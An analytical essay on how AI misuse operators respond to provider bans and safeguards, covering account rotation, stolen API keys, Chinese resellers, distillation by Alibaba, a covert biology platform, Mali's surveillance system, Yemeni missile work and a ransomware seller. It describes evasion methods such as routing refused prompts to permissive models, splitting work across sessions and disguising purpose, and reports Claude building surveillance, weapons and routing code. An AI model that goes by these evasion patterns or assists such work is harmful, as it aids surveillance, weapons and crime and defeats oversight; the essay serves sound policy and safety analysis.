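The Bangladeshi operator who rotated through 29 accounts was one person working from Gaibandha, a rural district. Each time the script ran, it prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions of pictures, all favouring the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which amounts to about 100 runs, or an average of three or four per account.

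Use per account was very low. Anthropic says the operator rotated accounts to get around both usage limits and detection, but it doesn't say that it had banned any of the 29 accounts before its investigation. The operator may never have had to replace a banned account.

The operator had to write the script and register the accounts, which one person could do without much money. But to escape the detections Anthropic built around the script's behaviour, the operator would have to change the script as well as the login. That isn't much work either, especially with a coding model. Anthropic doesn't report whether the operator came back.

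### Stolen keys

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. According to Anthropic, the hacktivist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist stole about 140,000 records from one of them, a platform for managing political campaigns, and some of those records included people's political opinions. The hacktivist also built a dark-web site where visitors could search by name for people associated with a political movement.

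To keep this access, the hacktivist built software that found exposed keys, checked that they worked and switched between them, so losing one key would have been a minor problem. To stop the campaign, Anthropic had to recognise the same person's work under several customers' names.

Stolen keys are harder to detect than fake accounts. A fake account has an invented owner and usually a short history, and the provider can ask for proof of identity. A stolen key belongs to a real customer who would pass that check and may have years of ordinary use behind them, and the thief's requests are mixed in with the customer's own. If a classifier flags some of those requests, the provider has to work out whether the customer is malicious, has a rogue employee or has lost a key. Cancelling the key immediately could break the customer's products, but waiting gives the thief more time.

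The customer may be better able than the provider to notice the theft, because it knows what its own software should be doing and it gets the bill. But a company that already spends heavily on AI could miss a few weeks of extra use.

Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, stole keys to AI services from several companies they had broken into, then switched their attack work to those keys. They had one key for about three weeks and used it to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity company and continue an attack on a nonprofit. One of them also used it to develop an online shop for stolen payment cards.

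Three weeks is a long time for this group, which in another attack went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. Anthropic doesn't say who discovered that the key was stolen, or whether the group had moved on to another key by then.

Getting the keys took the group very little extra work or money, because it found them during break-ins it was carrying out anyway. One member ran ten rented servers to search for credentials of all kinds, but mainly to get into companies. Anthropic also banned accounts associated with the group, so the group seems to have used stolen keys in addition to those accounts. Banning only the accounts would have left the group with whatever keys it still held.

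A stolen key gives a thief access only to the models its owner can use. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 stole an AI vendor's keys and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. Theft therefore works much better for getting models on general sale than for getting those a provider limits to a few approved customers.

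### A dating fraud with several suppliers

The Chinese studio behind the fake dating profiles used Claude on a much larger scale. Anthropic found roughly 2.36 million messages from two weeks in April 2026, in conversations with at least 25,000 people across more than 20 apps.

The studio bought most of its access from Chinese resellers, who supplied accounts and replaced them as needed. It also had throwaway organisations registered with Anthropic, and some employees held accounts directly. The studio had to pay the resellers and route its traffic through an American server, but the resellers did most of the work of getting accounts.

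Anthropic says it often closes accounts like these because they belong to a reseller network, before it knows what the customers are doing. The studio could still hold millions of conversations, so it was apparently able to keep operating despite routinely losing accounts. To do more lasting damage, Anthropic also had to identify the studio and ban its organisations and employees.

The studio used other companies' models to handle pictures and suggest replies, not as backups for Claude. Claude ran about three quarters of the profiles that users saw, and people the studio paid to chat and make video calls ran the rest. If Anthropic had cut off all of the studio's access at once, the Claude profiles would have stopped answering until the studio connected a replacement.

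The studio could probably have found a replacement model easily, because flirtatious conversation doesn't require an especially capable one and the studio was already using a different model to draft replies for its workers. Anthropic therefore shared its findings with the other AI companies involved. That could have interrupted the replies and pictures too, but Anthropic doesn't report what those companies did or whether the apps kept running.

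### Alibaba's second pool of accounts

The Alibaba case is clearer evidence that an operator can replace accounts after a ban. It concerns distillation, the training of one AI model on another's answers. Distillation is a standard technique, but Anthropic doesn't allow other companies to use Claude for it without permission and doesn't offer Claude in China.

Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to people affiliated with Alibaba. They wanted Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which Alibaba used to train its Qwen models. Alibaba first used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned these, Alibaba "quickly shifted its traffic" to a second pool. Anthropic doesn't say how quickly, or how many accounts the second pool contained.

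Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, so Alibaba was probably renting at least part of its access from a reseller that served several companies. Each account needed a plausible identity and a way to pay, and the cost of providing these adds up over thousands of accounts. A reseller can spread that cost over many customers and prepare replacement accounts before customers need them.

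Anthropic's figures for four Chinese companies give a rough idea of how much use each got from an account:

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges or requests | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | 13 |
| Zhipu | 273 | About 770,000 in ten days | 280 |
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million on the busiest day | 860 |

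Usage varied a lot around these averages, and the Alibaba figure is for a peak, but there seems to be a trade-off between using fewer accounts and keeping each one inconspicuous. Moonshot's accounts averaged six requests a day, well within what an ordinary user might send, so volume alone wouldn't have exposed them, though Moonshot needed thousands of accounts to keep the average that low. Zhipu needed far fewer, but each was more conspicuous, and it would have lost more capacity with each ban.

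The bans didn't undo the copying Alibaba had already done. Anthropic says the answers went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and whatever those answers added would stay in any weights Alibaba released.

Earlier enforcement doesn't seem to have discouraged these companies much. In February 2026, according to 袁, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and others of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges. Alibaba's total for May to July was more than nine times that. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but it can't explain why Alibaba had another pool of accounts to move to.

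### What resellers' customers risk

Resellers are easy to find in China. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports that the trade is growing rapidly.

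Most buyers of resold access are probably programmers and office workers who want a product that isn't available where they live. Their purchases help the minority who want access for something harmful, because they pay for most of the reseller's accounts and their ordinary requests make the harmful ones harder to pick out.

Buying from a reseller is risky, though. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different AI model. The software it gave customers also stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

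Other resellers provide the real model but keep copies of the conversations. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts to train its models. MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, set up its own reselling service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models, and Anthropic thinks MiniMax created it to collect users' conversations.

Buying access through a reseller to hide a misuse pipeline from the provider loses some of its benefit because the reseller can read the prompts, sell them or take any passwords they contain. The reseller is less likely than Anthropic to report a crime, but a criminal has little recourse if the reseller cheats them.

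If a reseller substituted a weaker model, it would matter more to some operations than others. A hacker who needs help with a difficult flaw might notice within a day that the model sold as Claude had become worse, while the owner of a fake news site might never notice or care. Neither would easily detect that the reseller was copying their conversations.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

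Microsoft acted directly against the sellers in a network it calls Storm-2139, which used stolen keys to reach several AI services, including Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into those who developed tools for getting around the services' safeguards, those who adapted the tools and sold access to them, and customers who used them to make images. Many of these were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

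Microsoft (2025) says it discovered the network in July 2024. That December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website central to the business. Seizing the site could disrupt everyone who bought access through it, while canceling a stolen key affects only the people using that key.

After the lawsuit's court papers became public in January 2025, members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were and blamed one another. Several people emailed Microsoft's lawyers with names and accusations, and one described a service with more than 3,500 users. Others published the lawyers' personal details.

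In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. In March it referred the case to American, British and European law enforcement.

There is no sign yet that anyone has gone to prison over Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its actions that runs to June 2026, mentions arrests in Nigeria over one phishing service and prison sentences in Egypt over another. For Storm-2139 it mentions only the seizure, which it says cut off the group's revenue. It doesn't give figures for that revenue or say whether the customers found another seller.

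The case probably frightened some of the people involved, since Microsoft says a number of them went silent. The same approach would be harder to use against the resellers in Beijing, who work fairly openly in a country where an American court order has little force.

Microsoft has better numbers for an older case involving ordinary Microsoft accounts. A Vietnamese group called Storm-1152 had created about 750 million fraudulent accounts for sale. In 2023, Microsoft and the security company Arkose Labs took action against the group, and Microsoft says sign-ups immediately fell by about 60%. Microsoft had been identifying about the same share of sign-ups as abusive, which would mean the action stopped nearly all the abusive ones.

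The list of Microsoft's actions describes the result differently, as a fall of about 60% in fraudulent sign-ups, which would mean about 40% continued. Either result is impressive, but it was measured just after the action and doesn't show how long the effect lasted. It also covers only fake accounts, not stolen AI keys, which thieves can use without signing up.

### Identity checks and bans on organisations

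Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes reports that Chinese companies, including ByteDance, had accessed Claude through foreign subsidiaries and other companies' cloud services. Under tighter Anthropic rules that took effect on 12 November 2026, a company cannot hold an account if someone in an unsupported country controls it, wherever its offices are. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* adds that eligibility also depends on where individual users live.

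Anthropic's identity checks should make fake accounts more expensive, because an operator needs a real person's documents or a convincing forgery for each one. The added cost is unclear. GTG-50020, the criminal who wanted the unreleased Claude model, had already automated ways around identity checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. The checks also don't prevent operators from using stolen keys.

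Identity checks also affect people who may have done nothing wrong. In Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, complained that Anthropic suspended them after they verified their identity. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason. EconoTimes found that some users lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. More generally, Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, around one in ten of those users appealed.

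Anthropic also tries to ban whole organisations instead of individual accounts. This makes it harder for an operator to shift work between accounts, but it can take longer, and the known accounts may keep working while investigators look for the others. If investigators miss some accounts, the operator can continue through those, as happened with Alibaba's second pool. A reseller platform serving biologists regained access within days of a ban in May 2026, even though Anthropic had worked with partners to take down its relay networks.

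Anthropic's stock market filing gives the best public indication of how much prohibited use gets past its controls. According to 袁, 5–7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later judged to have broken its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is between $1.65 billion and $2.3 billion. Much of this revenue probably came from ordinary work by people in China, and the figure is weak evidence of how much harm the customers did. But they bought a great deal of access before Anthropic judged that they had broken its rules. Stricter enforcement would also cost Anthropic a noticeable amount of income.

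### Behavioural signatures and tips

When an operator changes accounts, the pipeline often stays the same. The Kenyan operator used the same 50-tweet template for politics and for advertising shops, and Alibaba's software inserted a fixed prompt into every request. Anthropic builds detections from such patterns, as it did with the Bangladeshi script.

These signatures are probably most useful against operators who don't know how they were detected, because those who know can change the wording or the batch size. Anthropic repeatedly says it built new detections, but it doesn't say how many returning operators those detections have caught or how long the signatures remain useful.

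Tips from other companies have produced more visible results. OpenAI's tip exposed the Kenyan operator, who was moving between accounts and providers. Anthropic found no sign that the tweets had reached real people beyond the operator's own network.

In a second case, OpenAI received a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes scammers, very likely in Cambodia, who used a network of ChatGPT accounts to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. OpenAI banned the accounts, shared information with other companies and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return.

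This tip came later in the operation. The scammers' own messages suggest they had already dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom had lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI doesn't say how long it took to act on WhatsApp's information, or whether the scammers have tried to come back.

### Moving to a less protected model

Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, is the clearest case of a safeguard changing what an operator did. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, it wanted to copy American models' hacking skills. It started with Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, which also has stronger protections against misuse for hacking. According to Anthropic, these protections made Zhipu's attempts less useful, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable.

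Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they thought these models had weaker safeguards. They used the other company's model to solve hacking exercises and Opus mainly to grade its answers.

The protections on Fable therefore worked, in the sense that Zhipu stopped trying to copy its hacking skills. But Zhipu could still learn from a competitor's best model, so it may not have lost much by switching. It would have lost more if that competitor's safeguards had been as strong as Fable's, or if Anthropic had protected its older models equally well.

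## A covert biology research platform that returned within days of a ban

When Claude's safeguards hindered Zhipu's work, its staff chose other models themselves. A platform that gave biologists covert access to Claude had software that switched models for its customers automatically.

Anthropic found the platform in May 2026, after a misuse classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, which can help in developing vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. Although the classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, Anthropic investigated, partly because the application suggested that the researchers were civilians but placed the work at a military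 research institute.

### The platform and the ban

Investigators connected the request to a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists, at civilian and military institutions. Because the platform sent its customers' requests through a zero-retention channel, Anthropic had limited means of studying them. It could more easily monitor the developers, who used Claude through resellers and fake accounts outside that channel to help build the platform. The developers described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to being blocked, and they built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

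Anthropic doesn't say how long the platform had been running by then. It banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and warned other AI companies and government authorities.

The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were working from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the researchers were still reaching Claude through companies with zero-retention agreements. The researchers may never have lost access. The ban seems to have mainly affected the developers' accounts, which were probably the easiest part of the operation to replace.

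After the ban, the developers changed the platform to send biology prompts to other, more permissive models. They tested the change with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of those prompts reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers described the job as reducing unnecessary refusals. Many legitimate software companies want to do that too, so the request would have been hard to recognise as misuse.

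The new routing spared the researchers some refusals. It also kept their most suspicious requests away from Anthropic, whose investigation had begun with a blocked request. A competitor receiving those requests could investigate them too, if it was looking for this kind of misuse. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic didn't name the other model or say whether it answered. If it was about as capable as Claude and did answer, the block barely hindered the researchers.

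The chikungunya research also continued, and blocking the funding application didn't stop Claude from later helping to edit the project's outputs. Anthropic infers that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The outputs described the changes to the virus in less worrying terms than the application had, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the new description was accurate.

### A researcher left with the weakest models

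Anthropic's second case, also from May 2026, involved one researcher studying how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and causes disease beyond the lungs. Like the platform's customers, the researcher was in an unsupported region. The researcher connected through rented American servers and used a privacy-focused email service and an automatically generated username.

Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about the scientific literature, planning studies, analysing data, prioritising experiments and writing up the work. Anthropic thought the plan was at a very early stage, but that the research group probably had access to real virus samples.

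The classifiers confined the researcher to weak models: Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had given its older models lighter biology safeguards because tests had shown that they couldn't meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research.

The block on content had a more lasting effect than the ban on the platform's accounts. The platform's operator had new accounts within days, but a new account wouldn't have helped the bird flu researcher, because the classifier would have blocked the same request again.

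How much a content block hinders a user depends on the best other model that will do the work. The bird flu researcher apparently used weaker versions of Claude instead, although Anthropic couldn't have seen any use of other companies' models. The platform's developers could connect a new supplier once for dozens of researchers. A content block is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle to someone working alone than to the customers of a well-run reseller.

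Anthropic also deliberately moves users to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier detects a restricted biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user can still get help with much of the work, but not from Anthropic's strongest model.

In a third case, Opus 5 did much more than clerical work. In about an hour, it drafted a complete grant application for a reseller's customer, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Opus supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans. The classifiers allowed this because the application was explicitly about weakening a virus. Anthropic acknowledges that the same knowledge could help someone who wanted to strengthen one.

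### How far to trust the estimate of low uplift

Anthropic describes Claude's help to the bird flu researcher as "primarily clerical", which is odd because that help included study design. Anthropic may mean that the researcher could have done all of it without Claude, only more slowly. But in the cyber section of the same report, Anthropic measures uplift, the extra harm that AI makes possible, by speed as well as scale and depth. By that standard, saving an expert a lot of time would count.

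The best evidence for the estimate is the models' limited ability. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. The researcher used smaller relatives of these models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which probably fell short as well. The researcher also seems to have had a credible institutional affiliation and a laboratory, and presumably already knew much of what a weak model could explain.

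Other test results cast some doubt on the estimate. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude exceeded expert performance on several biology benchmarks, and that models sometimes beat scientists on questions in the scientists' own specialty. One benchmark, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests how well a model can troubleshoot virology work. However, the top scores may have come from stronger models than Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic cautioned that doing well on a quiz doesn't show how useful a model would be in practice.

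Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* helps explain why such results are difficult to interpret. Some biology benchmarks test textbook knowledge. One asks models to find errors inserted into public protocols, even though a real attacker could look up the correct version. SecureBio's test is closer to laboratory work because it targets practical knowledge that people usually gain through experience. A high score is therefore harder to dismiss, but it doesn't measure how much a model helped a particular researcher.

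Anthropic had reasons to favor either a low or a high estimate of uplift. A low estimate makes its classifiers look effective, while a high one would strengthen its case for restricting advanced biology to verified users. Outsiders can't check the estimate from the published account, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and details of the agents and techniques. It had good reasons to withhold them, since naming the scientists could expose them to harm and publishing the technical details could help someone else.

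Two outside experts, former assistant secretary of defence Andrew Weber and microbiologist Susan Monarez, reviewed the report before publication, according to Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. They commented to Volz on the danger of such research but didn't address whether Claude's help was minor. Nothing indicates that they read the underlying conversations, which they would have needed to check that estimate.

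The low estimate is plausible for the bird flu researcher because the models were weak, but we can infer little from it about the chikungunya project. Anthropic doesn't give a similar estimate of what the platform's customers got from Claude, and it may be unable to know what they got from the replacement models.

### Research that could serve either purpose

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research. Weber was less cautious and described the cases as involving "state-sponsored biological weapons developers".

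The published evidence doesn't support Weber's description. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the pathogens in the report are current public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. The US military also funds research on infectious diseases that could affect its troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know about the researchers' publications, their institution and its funding, and any other evidence of such a programme.

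Koblentz thought the hidden access could be a sign of secrecy, or just of scientists wanting the best tools. The second explanation seems more likely for most of the scientists. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It didn't say how many of the rest were cause for concern.

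Even knowing a scientist's intentions might not be enough. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

Anthropic's classifiers are meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to block everything that could be harmful. In two further cases, skilled researchers used Claude to work on venoms and toxins that might lead to either medicines or poisons, and the classifiers let most of this work through by design. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts because the users were in unsupported regions. If they had been in a supported country, they might have been able to continue.

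### Access for verified users

A classifier has to judge the request, and a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory might send the same one. Blocking it would deny the vaccine researchers useful help, but allowing it would also help the weapons researchers. This is why Anthropic wants to offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, where it would check users' accounts and institutions and retain enough data to detect misuse. The covert platform shows why retention matters, since its researchers kept using Claude through zero-retention partners after the ban.

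Until such programmes are widely available, much of the burden of these restrictions falls on legitimate researchers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that this would frustrate them. In August 2026, it changed the classifiers so that biology requests were switched to a weaker model about 85% less often. This mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

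At about the same time, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for researchers, but biology and chemistry researchers would be limited to Opus-class models for now.

In September, Anthropic offered a less restricted version of its best model, Claude Mythos 5.1, through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and that only American organisations could use Mythos at that stage. The restrictions may considerably hinder research. In one set of tests, nearly half of the proteins Mythos designed bound to their targets, compared with the 10–15% typical for the field. Anthropic doesn't give a comparable figure for Opus, so it is hard to say how much of this benefit unverified researchers miss.

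OpenAI has taken a similar approach with its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Independent scientists and small laboratories will probably find it harder to qualify than large universities and drug companies.

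*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, recommends matching restrictions to each tool's risk and preserving equitable access. Excluding whole countries is hard to reconcile with equitable access. A virologist with a legitimate project in an unsupported country has no approved way to use Claude, even if verified. An AI and biosecurity expert told Gounder anonymously that the published cases were consistent with legitimate researchers seeking the same help as their American and European colleagues.

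Weber would keep such exclusions for Russia, China and North Korea because, he says, they continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. The risk may justify the exclusions, but they would leave covert platforms with many ordinary customers, and a weapons researcher could be hard to identify among them.

Requiring verification for restricted biology features would probably have slowed the platform's return. New consumer subscriptions under false names wouldn't have unlocked those features. The operator would have needed access through a verified institution, either by theft or with an insider's help, and that access would have been much harder to replace within days. A verified laboratory could still misuse its access, however, or belong to a state programme whose purpose its own staff didn't know.

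Verification at Anthropic also can't control what other companies' models will answer. Gounder quotes Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who welcomed Anthropic's efforts but noted that they were voluntary. He said no US government policy requires companies to assess their models for national-security-level biological risks. The platform's developers had already connected it to more permissive models to prepare for stricter controls on Claude, so stronger verification at Anthropic alone might send more of their customers' work to those models.

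## Systems that keep working after the builder is banned

The covert biology platform needed a model, either Claude or a competitor's, every time a researcher asked a question. Other operations use the hosted model mainly for engineering and need it only while they build their systems. Unlike malware that calls a model while running, the finished systems contain no key for the provider to cancel, so banning the builder doesn't shut them down.

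### Mali's surveillance platform

The clearest case is Lakana 360, a platform that a consultant built with Claude for Mali's state intelligence service, ANSE. The consultant was one Claude subscriber, probably working independently in Bamako. Anthropic describes Claude as the project's "primary engineering workforce".

The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile operators, which together have about 25 million SIM cards. ANSE can use it to recognise someone's voice after they change SIM cards, to identify people who use encryption or a VPN, and to match people against the national biometric registry. A language model writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer chooses. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the dossier component. Human Rights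 Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures, so a dossier could put the person it describes in serious danger.

According to Anthropic, Claude designed the software but didn't analyse the dossiers, and the platform runs entirely on local models. Banning the consultant in Mali therefore didn't stop any dossiers. By contrast, a Chinese religious affairs office in the same set of cases had Claude itself compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong members, so banning its accounts should have stopped the work until the office found another model.

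Anthropic banned the consultant between January and July 2026. The ban disrupted the design work, but as Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) notes, Anthropic could not disable the system. Anthropic doesn't say how it noticed the consultant, how long the project had been running by then, or what the consultant did next. It also could not see the platform in operation, so it may not know how well the finished system works.

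Anthropic doesn't describe ANSE changing models because of the ban, though one press account could give that impression. Sabin (2026), in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, writes that cutting off Claude doesn't necessarily end an operation, and that Mali's government "ultimately just deployed its surveillance platform locally using other models". The platform used local models, so the ban did not interrupt it. If ANSE had been running it on Claude, the ban would at least have interrupted it while someone connected a replacement.

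Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Sabin that the company had seen other operators move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans caused them too much friction. But an intelligence service has a reason to run its models locally even if it never expects a ban, since otherwise it would be sending its intercepted calls to a foreign company. Other state surveillance systems may well end up running models locally for that reason alone.

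### Bans on unfinished projects

A ban can do more if it comes before the system is in use. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It linked the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets. Besides helping to build the platform, Claude was doing some of the analysis, sorting posts in batches of about 25 by their authors' location, demographic group and politics, so the company lost Claude's help with both.

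Still, the ban may have blocked only a new version of a product S2T already had. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a similar S2T product, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. Anthropic doesn't say whether S2T continued the new project with another model.

The weapons group in Yemen was also still developing its systems. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) notes that Houthi rebels control the area where the users were, though Anthropic doesn't name a group. The users had three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. They used Claude in place of human software engineers and ran several instances at once, one to write code, one to do research and one to review the code.

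Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work between sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. It test-fired the guided rocket, and when the test apparently failed, it returned to Claude within hours.

After the ban, the group still had its offline simulation toolkit, which runs without Claude or commercial engineering software and presumably lets the group keep trying out designs. But the toolkit can't replace an engineer when a real test fails. The simulation is based on its builders' assumptions about how a design will behave, and someone has to work out which assumption was wrong and change the software.

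The group's quick return to Claude suggests that it relied on the model for this kind of work, although members may have been able to do the work themselves and asked Claude because it was faster. Anthropic doesn't say what Claude answered or whether the toolkit already existed at the time of the test. If the toolkit did exist, the group evidently found it insufficient.

Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The rocket would presumably have needed more tests and repairs, and the two missile programmes were probably less advanced, since Anthropic reports no tests of either. The ban therefore took away help that the group was likely to want again, possibly for years.

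Anthropic says that in its weapons development cases, banning every account it could link to the operators "shut down the whole operation". That seems too strong for the Yemen case. The ban ended the group's known use of Claude, but the group kept its toolkit, its hardware and whatever code it had saved. Anthropic also says that the operators in these cases already had hardware expertise, and that it had only a limited view of the Yemeni programme as a whole. The group could also have switched to another company's model, though the information Anthropic shared with public and private partners may have made that harder.

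### The ransomware seller

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a ransomware seller in Britain who had a finished product but apparently little ability to maintain it. The seller had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware cost $400, a kit with a console for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding Windows programs from antivirus software cost $1,200.

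Anthropic concluded that the seller couldn't write the more complex parts of the product, such as the encryption, or fix problems in them without AI. Anthropic knew the seller mainly through their requests to Claude and their advertisements, and someone who hands all their programming to a model can look less capable than they are. But the conclusion is plausible, because the product became more sophisticated in stages as the seller kept prompting Claude.

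Anthropic banned the account and introduced new methods for detecting users who upload, modify or generate malware. It doesn't say when it banned the account, how many copies the seller sold, or whether the seller came back. If the ban came shortly before the report, the seller had been in business for about seven months.

The ban couldn't affect the copies already sold. Anthropic's technical description mentions no AI component in the ransomware, so a buyer could presumably keep using it without knowing that the seller had lost an account. The ban also didn't stop the seller from selling the last version again, since it was only a file.

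The seller lost the ability to change the product. If the program crashed on a buyer's target, or the decryption tool failed after a victim had paid, the seller would have had to find the fault without Claude. The seller would also have struggled to add features that competitors offered.

Antivirus detection would probably have been the seller's most urgent problem. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had Claude alter its malware once security products recognised it, but the seller could no longer do the same with the ransomware. The seller's $1,200 hiding tool would probably have lost its value fastest. The seller's service of disguising programs for individual customers could have suffered almost immediately if each job needed new work from Claude.

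The ban may have left the seller with a stock of ransomware that was slowly going out of date. Anthropic published nothing on how the ransomware performed afterwards, so how slowly is a guess.

This also assumes that the seller didn't find another model. Any AI model that could program would have worked, not just Claude, and one $400 sale would pay for many months of an ordinary subscription. The seller would have remained stuck only if a second provider refused the work or noticed it.

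The same report describes North Korean operatives who had obtained remote programming jobs at technology companies under false identities. They were similarly unskilled, and Anthropic found that they seemed unable to write code, fix it or communicate professionally without Claude. About 80% of their use was consistent with holding down a job. Employers expect new work all the time, so a ban could have exposed the operatives within days if they had no replacement for Claude, whereas the ransomware seller could still make money from work Claude had already done.

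### Who does the maintenance

Once a system is finished, which may happen very quickly, a ban can only stop its maintenance. In another case from 2025, malware that a Russian-speaking developer had made with Claude appeared on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The uploads came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine, which Anthropic took as a sign that the developer might already be using the malware against people.

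Losing maintenance matters more for systems that need frequent changes. The Yemeni group's simulation toolkit could stay useful for a long time with few changes, because the physical laws it models stay the same. Software that depends on other people's systems is more fragile. A security unit in the Iranian city of Qom used Claude to build a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected the identities of social media users. The unit was already using the extension when Anthropic banned its accounts. But social networks often redesign their sites, and any redesign might stop the extension from working until someone fixed it.

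The Qom unit and a related one used Claude to build new tools and, Anthropic says, to maintain some of their existing code. Anthropic banned all 16 of their accounts. Both units fed their results into a central case-management system called Arman. One of them had Claude build a new web interface for Arman from the system's source code, so at least the core of Arman existed before Claude worked on it. Losing Claude would have slowed improvements to Arman but left its files on Iranians intact.

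The operator's skill matters at least as much. The Russian-speaking developer knew a lot about the inner workings of Windows but relied heavily on Claude to write the code. After a ban, that developer could probably have kept developing the malware by hand, only more slowly, while the British seller might not have been able to continue at all.

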